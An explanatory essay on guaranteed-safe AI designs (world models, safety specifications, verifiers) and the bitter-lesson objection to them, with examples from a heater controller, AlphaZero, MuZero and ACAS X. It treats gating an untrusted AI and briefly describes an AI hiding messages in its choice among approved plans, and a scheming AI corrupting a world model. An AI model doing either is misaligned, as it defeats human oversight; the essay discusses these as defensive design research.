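# The bitter-lesson objection to guaranteed-safe AI, and the reply that AI can build the world models and specifications

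## What does a guaranteed-safe design need someone to build?

Guaranteed-safe AI is a family of designs in which an AI system's outputs carry a quantitative safety guarantee. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a May 2024 paper by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, introduced the name for several existing research agendas. The designs share three components. A world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification is a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable. A verifier checks whether the specification holds in the world model and, if it does, issues a certificate that other people can audit.

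The proposal grew out of dissatisfaction with testing. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, the founding thesis of a British government research programme, points out that an evaluation tests an AI model on only a finite set of questions. A bad answer reveals a problem, but good answers give little confidence about questions that weren't asked. Engineers in older fields can do better. Nora Ammann, a co-author of the proposal, recalled in *Guaranteed Safe AI?*, an episode of The Cognitive Revolution podcast, that something like a quarter of bridges in the 1870s collapsed within ten years. A civil engineer today can state the probability that a bridge will collapse under a given load, because she has a model of the bridge, a limit on the load and a calculation that connects the two.

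A guaranteed-safe AI design needs someone to write down a world model and a specification. Critics doubt that anyone can do this by hand at a useful scale. They cite Rich Sutton's "bitter lesson", the claim that general methods using more computation eventually outperform methods built on human knowledge. Proponents reply that AI can do most of the drafting and people can check it. A design small enough to work out on paper is the easiest way to see what needs drafting.

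### One output, from proposal to release

For example, an AI might choose the power of a heater in a single room every ten minutes. The AI may be a huge neural network that nobody understands. The world model takes two lines. In ten minutes, a heater at power *u* (0 for off, 1 for full) adds between 2*u* and 3*u* degrees, and the room loses between 0 and 1 degree to the outdoors. The one-line specification is that the temperature stays between 16 and 24 degrees.

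The room is at 20 degrees, and the AI proposes running the heater at full power for the next half hour. Before the plan reaches the heater, the verifier computes the lowest and highest temperatures the world model allows, which are 21 to 23 degrees after ten minutes and 22 to 26 after twenty. Since 26 breaks the specification, the verifier rejects the plan, even though the real room might never have passed 24.

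Now the AI proposes ten minutes at full power and twenty minutes off. The ranges come out at 21 to 23, then 20 to 23, then 19 to 23. All of them lie inside the permitted band, so the verifier releases the plan. The list of ranges is the certificate, and anyone can check it by redoing half a dozen sums.

Most real guarantees would be probabilistic. Suppose the engineers can vouch for those ranges unless a window blows open, which has a one-in-a-million chance of happening in any ten minutes. Over three steps, that chance adds up to at most three in a million, so the certificate now bounds the risk of leaving the band at that figure. The verifier compares the bound with a threshold that people have to choose. Ammann saw this as an advantage of the design, because the public can debate an explicit specification and an explicit level of risk, which it can hardly do with the inside of a neural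 network.

A refusal leaves the heater without instructions, so a practical design needs a backup. One option is to run the heater at half power below 20 degrees and switch it off otherwise. At half power the heater adds between 1 and 1.5 degrees while the room loses at most 1, so a room below 20 never gets colder and never rises past 21.5. With the heater off, a room at 20 or above cools by at most a degree and never gets warmer. A room that starts between 16 and 24 degrees therefore stays in that range for as long as the model remains accurate.

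Given that result, the verifier can check less of the AI's plan. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a later post by one of the paper's co-authors, describes the black-box simplex architecture, in which the verifier only has to confirm that the next few steps leave the system in a state from which the backup can recover. The backup's proof covers everything after those steps. Under that rule, the AI's first plan would have run for ten minutes before the backup took over.

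Both proofs depend on the same two-line world model, though. If the thermometer reads 18 after ten minutes at full power, when the model predicted at least 21, the model is wrong and the backup's proof fails too. Designers therefore add a runtime monitor that compares readings with predictions. Dalrymple also wants the backup to have stronger guarantees than the main controller across a wider range of situations, accepting somewhat worse performance. A backup that just cuts the power would need far weaker assumptions to avoid overheating, but it would let the room go cold.

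In the first comment on the co-author's post, someone who is evidently the critic Zac Hatfield-Dodds calls monitoring an excellent idea that "would be entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee". This is a fair objection to the word "guaranteed" but a weaker one to the design, because the guarantee was only ever relative to a world model, and the monitor is there to detect when that model is wrong.

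### Sound models and useless ones

The heater model is a sound overapproximation, which means it allows everything the real system can do, and possibly more. A proof of safety in the model therefore carries over to the real system. The model never predicts an exact temperature, but its predictions can still be accurate. The co-author's post gives the example of a model that predicts only that a temperature will be less than 50.

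In formal methods, a model is sound if everything it implies is true, and complete if everything true follows from it. A safety guarantee needs a sound model but not a complete one. The guarantee also has to handle two kinds of uncertainty, both of which arise with the heater. The engineers can estimate the probability that the window blows open. For the heat loss, they know only a range and can't say which values in it are more likely, so a proof must cover the worst value.

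Soundness alone is easy to achieve. If the model allows a heat loss of anything between 0 and 20 degrees, it is sound for a draughty barn as well as a bedroom. But under that model, ten minutes at full power might leave the room at 2 degrees, so no plan passes and the heater never runs. The engineers could get a certificate again by weakening the specification to permit any temperature between 0 and 1,000 degrees for the next ten minutes, but the guarantee would be vacuous, meaning true but too weak to be useful. The skilled part of the work is finding ranges wide enough to be true and narrow enough to let the system do its job.

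Whether anyone can build sound overapproximations outside tidy domains is a large part of the dispute. Hatfield-Dodds calls the claim that non-vacuous ones are feasible "risible", and another commenter asked how one would even begin to produce one for human psychology. The post's author does not offer the approach as a cure for all AI risk, and she grants that the systems whose verified properties people rely on today are laborious to make and simpler than the ones that matter. Her case for going further relies on AI speeding up the modelling.

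In the discussion beneath the paper by Dalrymple and colleagues, a defender argued that the world model need only predict the variables that the specification mentions, within the range of outputs the AI may produce. Engineers, for example, can prove that a bridge will withstand an earthquake of a given magnitude without modelling the earth's climate. A sceptic replied that those few variables may depend on almost anything. If an AI writes software, a useful world model must tell safe code from code that hides an unknown security hole, since a cautious model that could not tell them apart would block every program. The sceptic thought that making this distinction probably takes nearly as much intelligence as the AI itself has.

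The two were arguing from different cases, and each has the stronger argument for their own. A heater's temperature depends on a few quantities that an engineer can bound, but the harm that software might do depends on what the software means, which no short list of quantities captures.

### Finding a proof and checking one

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a specification, with a machine checking the proof. The proof for the heater could be written by hand. The proof for a power grid with thousands of components may be too long for anyone to read with full attention, so people write such proofs in a proof assistant, a program such as Lean, Isabelle or Rocq that checks that every step follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule.

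A small part of the proof assistant, the trusted kernel, checks every step. The rest of the software can be full of mistakes, and the person or program that suggested the proof can make them too, because the kernel rejects any bad step. A mistake in the kernel itself could let a false theorem through, so its developers keep it small enough for other people to read all of it.

The arrangement works because checking an answer is much easier than finding one. Anyone can confirm in a minute that 83 times 97 is 8,051, but finding those factors from 8,051 alone takes a search. With proofs, the gap grows quickly as the number of steps increases. If a prover faces ten plausible moves at each of thirty steps, there are 10³⁰ possible sequences to search, while the checker goes through thirty steps once. Dalrymple wants to use this difference by having black-box AI systems do the searching and produce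 certificates. An algorithm simple enough for people to understand and verify by hand would then check the certificates.

The heater's backup rule shows the same division of labour on a small scale. Someone had to think of half power and the 20-degree switch, but confirming that the room stays in its band took two cases and a little arithmetic. For harder systems, Dalrymple lists several established kinds of certificate. Barrier certificates prove that a system never crosses a boundary between its safe and unsafe states. Bound propagation passes ranges of values through a neural network layer by layer, much as the heater's ranges passed from one ten-minute step to the next.

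The kernel can confirm that a proof establishes a statement, but not that the statement is the right one. If the specification reads "16 to 24" and the thermometer reports Fahrenheit, a controller with a flawless proof will keep the room below freezing. The kernel also doesn't remove the difficulty of large world models. The sceptic in the discussion thread observed that the more computation a world model takes to run, the harder it is to prove anything about its predictions, and a detailed simulation may take too much computation to run on many inputs.

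### Outputs, not weights

The heater example required no proof about the large AI. The verifier never examined its weights, the billions of learned numbers that determine its behaviour. Ammann put the AI outside the three components and was agnostic about how its developers had built it. She compared the scheme to older proposals for "boxing" an AI, except that here a proposed action has to pass a gate before it can affect the world.

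This means the designers don't have to understand the AI or trust its motives. It also limits what they can promise, because an output may satisfy the specification and also do something else. If 1,024 heating plans all pass the check, the AI's choice among them could carry ten bits of hidden message to anyone who knows how to read it. The co-author's post proposes requiring a proof that the solution is unique as well as correct. The AI can then only give the one right answer or decline, which limits the message to a single bit. Where uniqueness is too strict a requirement, designers could instead limit how much information the choice contains.

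People can sometimes verify a learned component directly if it is small or specialised enough. Dalrymple's plan includes adapting a powerful model into a network built for verifiability, then proving properties of that network's behaviour as a controller. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists a related route, in which researchers distil part of what a model has learned into formally verified code. It illustrates the limits with the example of a physicist, who could typically program a rocket-steering algorithm she had discovered, but not the image processing she uses to recognise her mother.

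### Three ladders

Dalrymple and colleagues do not insist on one way of building each component. They grade the options on ladders, where a higher rung gives more assurance if someone manages to reach it. The ladder for world models runs as follows:

- Level 0: no explicit world model. Assumptions about the world stay buried in the training data and the code.
- Level 1: a trained black-box simulator, which predicts what will happen but which people cannot read.
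- Level 2: a machine-learned generator of probabilistic causal models (models of what causes what, and with what odds), which people can test against models from the scientific literature.
- Level 3: probabilistic causal models, possibly machine-generated, that human experts have fully audited.
- Level 4: models with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of physical laws.
- Level 5: no particular model, because the guarantee holds in every possible world.

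For the heater, level 1 might be a network trained on a year of thermometer readings. It would be in the spirit of level 3 for a heating engineer to review the two-line model, confirm that its ranges were right and approve it. For level 4, someone would have to derive the ranges from thermodynamics.

Specifications are ranked from level 0, where there is none, to level 7. At level 5, an AI synthesises parts of the specification and people audit them. Verifiers are ranked from level 0 to level 10. At level 6, according to Dalrymple, an AI reasons coherently about the world model. Level 7 adds an adversarial search for the worst case. Level 8 adds a bound on how far the estimate may still be from the truth after a finite amount of computation. Level 9 gives a sound upper limit on the probability of breaking the specification, with a proof certificate.

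Dalrymple counts verifier levels 7 to 9 as guaranteed-safe. The lowest level on the world-model and specification scales is excluded by definition, because a verifier has nothing to check without a world model or a specification. A level 7 verifier can use a method that is certain to converge on the right answer only given unlimited computation, which is weaker than what most people understand by a proof.

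A high level on one scale also doesn't make up for a low level on another. A level 9 certificate relative to a level 1 world model is a rigorous proof about a simulator that nobody can read, so nobody can confirm by reading it that the simulator allows everything the real world might do. The bitter-lesson objection is strongest here, because Sutton's argument favours trained simulators of this kind.

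Proponents answer the bitter-lesson objection with level 3 world models and level 5 specifications, which people must audit but need not write. Ammann said that modelling by hand might work in a sufficiently simple domain but is "just not tractable" in most of the domains that interest her. Both camps therefore largely agree that building by hand will not be enough, but they disagree about what machine drafting can add.

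### What has to be written

Scaled up from a heater to a grid or a hospital, a guaranteed-safe design calls for these artifacts:

- a world model, in a language that people can understand and proof software can process;
- a safety specification in the same terms, with a threshold for acceptable risk;
- a proof or other certificate for each plan or controller that goes into use;
- a verifier, including a checker simple enough to trust.

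The design also needs a runtime monitor and a backup controller, and the backup needs its own specification and proof. Each item on the list can be hand-built, meaning people write it line by line, or human-checked, meaning a machine drafts it and people, or a proof checker they trust, review it. The dispute is over whether either method can produce these items for systems much larger than a heater, and make them tight enough for the guarantees to be useful.

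## What is the bitter lesson, and why is it raised against these designs?

People who doubt that anyone can write down a useful world model often cite *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), an essay by Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (the study of machines that learn by trial, error and reward). Sutton looked back over seventy years of AI research and concluded that general methods that exploit computation eventually beat methods built on human knowledge, and by a large margin.

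Sutton's explanation is that the cost of a unit of computation has fallen exponentially for decades, yet most researchers work as though their computers will never get faster. On that assumption, adding human knowledge is one of the few ways to improve a program. Suppose a team writes rules that make its program as strong as it would be on a computer four times as fast. If the price of computation halves every two years, a rival without the rules catches up in four years and has 32 times its original computation after ten. The team could buy faster computers too, and Sutton accepts that knowledge and computation need not conflict, but he thinks they do in practice. Researchers have limited time to divide between the two, they grow attached to their approach, and hand-added knowledge complicates a program in ways that make extra computation harder to use.

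The chess program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive, deep search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. Search also succeeded in Go twenty years later, with programs that learned to judge positions by playing against themselves. In a 1970s speech-recognition competition sponsored by DARPA, the US military's research agency, statistical methods that did much more computation beat entries that built in knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract. Computer-vision researchers once searched images for edges or generalized cylinders. Modern neural networks build in little more than convolution, which applies the same small filter all over an image, and they perform much better.

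Sutton sees one pattern in all of this. Researchers build what they know into their systems, which helps at first and feels satisfying. Progress then levels off, and the breakthrough comes from someone who scales up search and learning instead. He advises developers to stop building in ideas about space, objects, symmetries or other agents, because these things are endlessly complex. He wants them to build in only the "meta-methods" that can find and capture this complexity, and to leave the search for good approximations to those methods.

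The history of computer chess is more mixed than this suggests. Sutton (2001), in *Verification, The Key to AI*, had himself noted that Deep Blue, the 1997 winner, relied on a position-scoring function that people had tuned. Nearly two decades later, the best chess programs still worked that way. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, described how Stockfish, the 2016 computer champion, scored a position by adding up handcrafted features such as pawn structure and king safety. Programs that learned eventually beat those that used hand-written knowledge, but for twenty years before that, the best programs combined such knowledge with search.

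### Knowledge that a machine can check for itself

Sutton's 2001 essay bears more directly on guaranteed-safe AI than "The Bitter Lesson" does. It proposed a Verification Principle, which holds that an AI can build and maintain knowledge only to the extent that it can check that knowledge itself. Early chess programmers wrote rules for which move to make in which kind of position. As they added more rules, the rules interfered more with one another and the programs became brittle. Deep Blue did better because it searched ahead to see where each move led, so nobody had to tell it which move was good.

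But Deep Blue, like nearly every planning program, still depended on people to specify what each move does. Sutton thought this was fine for chess, which has few legal moves with definite results, but hopeless for ordinary life, where someone carrying a bagel to a colleague's office doesn't know whether the colleague will be there. He complained that AI researchers nonetheless assumed people would enter all such "action models" accurately by hand.

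A guaranteed-safe world model is an action model of this kind. Sutton's objection applies to checking the model as well as writing it. He argued that as long as people have to find and correct the errors, a body of knowledge can't grow larger than people can monitor and understand. He summed this up in the maxim "Never program anything bigger than your head". The limit still applies when an AI writes the model if people have to check it.

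Proofs differ because a proof assistant checks them mechanically. In a 2026 talk reported in The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science*, Sutton described discovery as a cycle of producing variations, evaluating them and keeping the good ones. He said that ordinary generative AI lacks the evaluation step, which can come from a person or from a clear test such as a checkmate, a successful program run or a formally valid proof. His examples of AI systems capable of real discovery include AlphaProof, which proves mathematical theorems. By Sutton's standard, searching for formal proofs is therefore the kind of method that wins.

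He made a similar distinction a year earlier in *Richard Sutton*, a podcast interview from September 2025. Patel asked him why AI systems that had won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad could not extend their success to other domains. Sutton answered that mathematics is mostly computation, much like standard planning, whereas the empirical world "has to be learned". An agent needs a model of what its actions will cause, and in his view it gets one by acting and watching the result. He denied that language models have such a model, arguing that they can predict what a person would say but not what will happen.

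Patel had assumed that language models were the bitter lesson's great success. Sutton found it hard to say whether they were, because they use massive computation but also build in a great deal of human knowledge. He expects systems that learn from experience to overtake them. Patel suggested that language models might still serve as a starting point. Sutton replied that starting with human knowledge and adding the scalable method later is always possible in principle, but has always turned out badly in practice because people get locked into the first approach.

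Many AI researchers in 2026 would dispute his view of language models, but the objection to guaranteed-safe AI doesn't depend on it. In the same interview, Patel asked whether hand-crafted solutions might make sense again once AI systems could do the research themselves, in numbers that grew with computation. This is close to what proponents of guaranteed-safe AI hope for. Sutton was unpersuaded at first, because game-playing programs had improved by dropping expert knowledge. He then said that the lesson was "an empirical observation about a particular period in history" and need not apply to the next seventy years.

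### The objection, step by step

Applied to guaranteed-safe AI, the argument runs as follows:

1. These designs need explicit knowledge of the world, in the form of a world model and a safety specification.
2. Explicit knowledge has repeatedly lost to learning as computation became cheaper.
3. Therefore, learned systems without such knowledge will leave these designs behind.

The designs that proponents want to build do rely on explicit knowledge. Dalrymple and colleagues allow a trained black-box simulator at a low level of their scale of world models, but the levels that proponents aim for require a model that experts can audit. Sutton's essay, however, is about researchers who build knowledge into an agent to make it more capable. In a guaranteed-safe design, the explicit knowledge is in the gate, and the agent behind it can be as thoroughly learned as its developers like.

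Explicit knowledge did lose in Sutton's four fields, but it lost contests over typical performance. Nobody in the speech competition, for example, had to bound a worst case. In the heater example, a network trained on a year of thermometer readings might be wrong by a fifth of a degree on an average night and by five degrees on a few unusual ones. The two-line model gives only a range two degrees wide after ten minutes at full power, but the true temperature always falls inside it. The network would easily win a forecasting contest, but an engineer who has to promise that the room will stay below 24 degrees needs the two-line model, because she knows how wrong it can be.

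Speech researchers failed to write down how people talk well enough to transcribe them, and a critic can argue that it looks no easier to write down a range that always contains what people will do next and is still narrow enough to be useful. Nora Ammann concedes much of this in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She considers natural language too open a domain for formal safety specifications and recommends the approach for domains like electrical grids and supply chains, where the science is solid and chaotic dynamics don't dominate. The historical record therefore counts heavily against explicit models of conversation but only a little against explicit models of electrical transformers and power lines.

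### Will learned systems leave them behind?

Even a sound and useful gate might lose in the market. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains the widely used software-testing program Hypothesis, made an argument of this kind in a talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He would happily use explicit software where it outperforms machine learning, but he did not expect it to do so at the things machine learning does best. Those tasks form a "residual" that people will give to learned systems because nothing else does them as well, and someone will still have to deal with the risks there.

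He directed this objection at a proposal to have AI write formally verified tools instead of building generally capable AI. It applies less to a gatekeeper design, because the learned system still does the work and the explicit part only approves or refuses its plans. But it applies to some extent, because a gate that refuses many good plans makes the whole system less useful, and a company with no gate can offer the plans its rival's gate refused.

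Hatfield-Dodds separately objected that gatekeepers move the problem without solving it. Someone must still show that the world model matches the world closely enough, and he would rather that person spent the time working directly through the ways things could go wrong. The objection has some force, but a written world model also shows which dangers its builders considered, and other people can criticise it.

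Part of Ammann's answer is to accept the residual. She hopes that many narrow applications will together cover much of what is needed. One commenter on her post asked for an estimate of the fraction of economically valuable work that a formally verified regime could include. If that fraction is large, other safety methods can handle the residual, but if it is small, most of the risk lies outside the gate. Ammann and her co-authors also want governments to require high assurance from AI above some level of risk, as they do for aircraft and nuclear plants. An ungated rival has no competitive advantage where the law forbids it to operate.

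### Is AI-assisted modelling an exception?

Ammann also answers the bitter lesson. She reads it as an argument against hard-coded heuristics and in favour of anything that scales well through parallel computation, chiefly learning and search. An AI that helps to write formal models or searches for proofs is using learning and search, so its method is the kind Sutton recommends, even though its output is symbolic. Britain's Safeguarded AI programme relies on much the same reply.

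She has in mind an assistant for experts that would suggest parts of a model on request, propose edits, and look for surprising consequences that reveal a mistake or a gap. She does not want to automate the whole job, because a mistaken or scheming AI could then corrupt the model that the guarantee depends on. Experts would stay in charge and be able to read everything.

Ammann's reading fits part of Sutton's essay. Sutton wants methods, not people, to search for good approximations, and his argument doesn't require the result to be a neural network. But besides heuristics, he warns against building in simple ways of thinking about space and objects, and a readable world model is bound to contain some of these. Human review, which Ammann adds for safety, is also the part of her scheme that computation speeds up least.

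### Who writes it, what form it takes, who checks it, and whether it scales

The bitter lesson is hard to apply here because it combines four properties that used to occur together. People wrote the old speech and vision systems, could read them, and checked them, and faster computers did little to improve the knowledge they contained. Trained networks differ on all four. This dispute is mostly about AI-drafted artifacts, which fall in between.

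| Artifact | Who writes it | Form | Who or what checks it | Effect of more computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-built world model | Engineers | Explicit | Engineers, tests against data | Small |
| Human-checked world model | An AI | Explicit | Engineers, tests against data | Speeds up drafting, not reading |
| Learned world model | A training process | Network weights | Tests against data | Large |
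| Machine-checked proof | An AI | Formal proof | A trusted kernel | Speeds up search and checking |

A world model written by hand can be identical to one drafted by an AI and checked by a human, but the time needed to make them changes differently as computation grows. Suppose an engineer needs ninety hours to write a model and ten to review it. An AI that drafts it instantly cuts the job from a hundred hours to ten. A thousand times more computation then saves no more time, because the ten hours of review remain. If the AI writes a model ten times as long, the review takes a hundred hours, as long as the whole original job.

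Proofs are easier to check, because a kernel verifies them and people need only understand the statement proved. The bitter lesson is therefore a weaker objection to proofs than to world models and specifications, which are checked partly by human judgement. Having AI draft world models and specifications may avoid the problem in Sutton's 2019 lesson, while having people review them conflicts with his 2001 maxim.

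### AlphaZero kept the rules

Two game-playing programs from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, show the difference between these properties unusually well. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), a survey of reinforcement learning in games, no scientist ever found successful heuristics for Go, and programs had to learn that knowledge from recorded games or by playing against themselves. The rules of Go, by contrast, are easy to write down. AlphaZero, a single algorithm that Silver and colleagues introduced in 2017, learned Go, chess and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) using the rules but no hand-written heuristics.

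AlphaZero's neural network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move, **p**, and an estimate of the final result, *v*. To choose a move during training, AlphaZero runs 800 simulations from the current position. Each one follows moves that have a high probability under the network and that the search has not yet tried often, until it reaches a new position, which the network evaluates. After the game, training moves *v* closer to the actual result *z*, and **p** closer to the proportions **π** in which the search tried each move, by minimising (*z* − *v*)² − **π** · log **p** plus a small penalty on large weights. As the network improves, the search also improves and provides better targets for further training.

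AlphaZero uses the exact rules of the game, in hand-written code, in every simulation. The code computes the position after each move, determines when the game has ended, and scores the final position. The developers also used the rules to structure the network's inputs and outputs. In the terms of guaranteed-safe AI, AlphaZero searched with an explicit and perfectly accurate world model.

AlphaZero beat Stockfish without losing any of 100 games, winning 28 and drawing 72, while examining about 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million. Against Elmo, the champion shogi program, it won 90 games out of 100 and lost 8. Stockfish had human-designed features, an opening book and many rules for pruning its search, and AlphaZero used none of them. The result supports Sutton on how to judge whether a position is good, and it shows that a learning system that scales can include a readable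 model of how the game works.

AlphaZero's success at chess doesn't show that exact models are available in other domains. As Sutton remarked in 2001, chess is close to the easiest case imaginable, because its rules are short and complete. AlphaZero also didn't prove anything about its play, since 800 simulations cover only a tiny fraction of the possible continuations. The closest thing to a guarantee in the match was the endgame tablebase available to the developers of Stockfish, the losing program. Other programmers had computed it by working backwards through every position with six or fewer pieces, and sometimes seven, and it gives the best move in each with certainty. Exact rules made that certainty possible, but only for positions with few enough pieces to enumerate.

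### MuZero learned its own

Two years later, *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) presented MuZero, which removed the built-in rules too. It kept AlphaZero's style of search but replaced the simulator with a trained network. One part of the network turns the board into a hidden state, a long list of numbers. A second takes a hidden state and a possible move and produces the next hidden state and any immediate reward. A third estimates good moves and the likely result from a hidden state, much as AlphaZero's network did from a real position. During training, the developers ran the model five steps ahead and adjusted all three parts together to make the predictions match what the search and the real game had produced.

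MuZero equalled AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it at Go. It set a new record across 57 Atari games, where earlier programs that planned with a model had done poorly. MuZero trained with about a tenth of a second of search per move, but in Go its learned model still matched a program given the exact rules when both searched for ten seconds.

This is good evidence that strong planning does not require an explicit world model, provided that the program can practise. MuZero learned by playing games in a real environment, where the actual rules decided who won. A grid operator cannot let an AI repeatedly cause blackouts to learn what causes them, so it would need a simulator, which again raises the question of who builds it.

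MuZero's model would also make a poor basis for a guarantee. Schrittwieser and colleagues did not require its hidden state to match the true state of the game, or even to hold enough information to reconstruct the board. The model only has to predict moves, results and rewards. A safety specification sets a condition on the world, such as a temperature staying below 24 degrees, and a model like MuZero's may contain nothing that corresponds to the temperature.

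The accuracy of MuZero's model is also uneven. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) studies agents trained on two simple control tasks and the Atari game Breakout, comparing the reward each agent's model predicted for a sequence of actions with the reward the sequence actually earned. The predictions were generally too inaccurate to evaluate a strategy, and they grew worse the more the strategy differed from the one that had generated the training data. MuZero plays well anyway because its search favours familiar moves, for which the model is more reliable. But a verifier has to judge whatever plan the AI proposes, including unfamiliar plans, which most need checking.

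Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, trained an additional network to turn MuZero's hidden states back into pictures. In Go and the simpler board game Gomoku, the pictures stayed accurate for a few steps but had blurred by the twentieth. In the Atari games, small moving objects, such as the ball in Breakout, were missing from the pictures. Planning compensated for the errors, though very large searches could make play worse. The experiment suggests that people can recover some meaning from a learned model, but not enough to audit it.

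Silver and colleagues explained why this type of search can tolerate mistakes. It averages the evaluations of many positions, so errors tend to cancel out, whereas a search that assumes the worst at each step carries the largest error through to its final evaluation. A safety proof is similarly vulnerable to a single error. A game-playing system can still play well if its learned model misjudges one plan in a thousand, but a powerful AI looking for plans that will pass the gate may find that one, and a single unsafe plan that passes breaks the guarantee.

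MuZero still uses the game's written rules in one place. It may consider any move in its imagined games, but when it chooses a move to play, a list of legal moves from the real game rules out all others. It therefore cannot play an illegal move, whatever the network has learned. This small guarantee about a learned planner comes from an explicit rule applied when the planner acts.

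## How far can hand-built world models go?

People could write down every legal move in Go because they invented the game. Wet rails and air resistance are not human inventions, but engineers have modelled trains and aircraft well enough to support proofs, and passengers rely on those models every day. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* lists aviation, railways and autonomous vehicles among the fields where designs of this kind already have uses or soon will.

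A railway is about the easiest system to model by hand. A train moves along a line, and the main specification is that no two trains occupy the same stretch of it. If the brakes can always slow the train by at least 1 metre per second every second, a train travelling at 20 metres per second stops within 20² / (2 × 1) = 200 metres. If wet leaves can halve the braking, it stops within 400 metres. A signalling system that keeps 400 metres of track clear ahead of every train is safe without anyone predicting where a given train will stop, though the line carries a few fewer trains an hour. Railway companies also simplified the problem before anyone modelled it, by fencing off the track and keeping other vehicles away.

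### Two aircraft on a collision course

ACAS X, an aircraft collision avoidance system that the US Federal Aviation Administration developed and has since deployed, is a harder case. It alerts pilots who are about to pass too close to another aircraft and tells them to climb or descend. Its designers computed these instructions in advance by optimising over a probabilistic model of how aircraft move, and stored them in a table. In *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2015), Jean-Baptiste Jeannin and colleagues wrote a second, much simpler model to find out when those instructions are safe.

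In the basic version of that model, two aircraft approach each other at a constant horizontal speed. When one pilot receives an instruction such as "climb at 1,500 feet per minute", that aircraft accelerates upwards at a quarter of gravity or more until it reaches that rate, while the other holds its course. The researchers wanted to prove that the aircraft never come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other at the same time. They used a theorem prover built for systems that mix continuous motion with discrete decisions to derive and prove conditions on position and speed under which an instruction keeps the aircraft apart.

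Suppose both aircraft are level at the same height and closing at 1,000 feet per second. The climbing aircraft gains 39 feet in the roughly 3 seconds it takes to reach its target of 25 feet per second, and it is 100 feet up after 5.6 seconds. The instruction is safe if the aircraft are more than about 6,050 feet apart when the pilot receives it. If the pilot takes five seconds to react (a fuller version of the model includes a delay), the aircraft need to be about 11,050 feet apart. When the researchers compared their conditions with the table in the real system, they found some instructions that conflicted with the theorem and needed further analysis in simulation.

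The model leaves out a great deal, including equipment failures and pilots who don't follow instructions. In the basic version, the other aircraft never changes course. If both aircraft climbed at the same rate, the vertical gap between them would never open. Airlines reduce this danger by fitting systems that coordinate so that one aircraft climbs while the other descends. Like the fences along the railway, this coordination makes the world easier to model.

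Engineers have verified parts of self-driving cars, but not a whole car. Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the guaranteed-safe AI proposal, notes that engineers already know how to verify software, operating systems and chips, but that the AI driving the car and the society it drives through are harder. He expects that manufacturers will need to publish machine-checkable certificates covering every level before the public trusts them. When David Manheim tried to write out a guarantee for a self-driving car in 2024, most commenters objected to assumptions he had not stated. *September 2024 Progress in Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), a newsletter, reports that he kept adding assumptions, eventually even to the title of his post. Tom Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher, suggested renaming the field "provable safety modulo assumptions" and measuring progress by how far people could reduce the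 assumptions. By that measure, adding the pilot's delay to the ACAS X model was progress.

### Proofs about symbols

Andrew Dickson argued in 2024 that successes like these will not extend to the dangers people most fear from AI. He pointed out that proofs are about rules and symbols, not the physical world. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a tool called PropCheck to check part of the computer system that guided the Perseverance lander to the surface of Mars in 2021. Simulation follows one sequence of inputs at a time, whereas PropCheck explores every state the design can reach, so the engineers could rule out design errors for all permitted inputs. Their proofs did not cover the physical landing or a transistor failing during the descent. Dickson cited estimates that about half of all Mars missions have failed and that software accounts for about a fifth of the risk. On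 those figures, perfect software would raise a mission's chance of success only from 50 to 60 per cent.

The same mismatch between model and reality can occur inside a computer. Symbolic Software (2026) reported an error in libcrux, a formally verified cryptographic library. Its developers had proved parts of the code correct using axioms about what certain processor instructions do, but the axioms were false, so the proofs did not show that the code was correct. This happened even though chip makers publish manuals that define every instruction, which is as close to a complete description as the physical world offers. The post *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* (2025) makes the general point that a proof can assure us that software matches its specification, but not that the specification matches the world.

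Proponents accept this, since they have always said that a guarantee is relative to a model. Dickson's stronger claim is that the gravest threats are too complex to model at all. Omohundro and the physicist Max Tegmark had suggested in 2023 that DNA synthesis machines should not operate without a proof of safety. Dickson argued that knowing precisely what a new virus would do to people would require simulating the virus and a human body for years. The leading simulation in 2022 covered twenty minutes of one minimal cell's life, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them far more complicated than that one. Zac Hatfield-Dodds made the same complaint in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, estimating that the proposal would require a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

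Dickson added that even a perfect simulator would need starting data that nobody has. Scientists at Google had mapped a cubic millimetre of human brain, about a millionth of the whole. The map filled 1.4 petabytes and still needed people to correct it.

### Bounds in place of predictions

Nora Ammann argues in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that safety rarely requires a simulation. An accurate bound on a temperature, unlike an exact prediction, can hold whatever each molecule does, so engineers don't need complete data on where the molecules started. They can also choose how much detail to include. Her example is a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in simulation. The contact between the soft rubber and the ball was the hardest part to model, but an approximation with three extra springs was good enough for the robot to beat most human players. As Ammann acknowledges,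 nobody has certified how far off the spring approximation can be, so the robot is evidence that crude models can be useful, but not yet that they can support a guarantee.

Her answer on viruses is more ambitious. A virus has to get into a cell before it can infect anyone, so scientists could model how its proteins interact with human cells instead of simulating a whole body. They would pair each protein the virus codes for with each protein on the surface of human cells, and model each pair within a patch of membrane 100 nanometres in radius to see whether the viral protein could get the virus inside. If no pair allows entry, the virus can't infect a human. The test is conservative, and Ammann notes that it would also block some helpful gene therapies.

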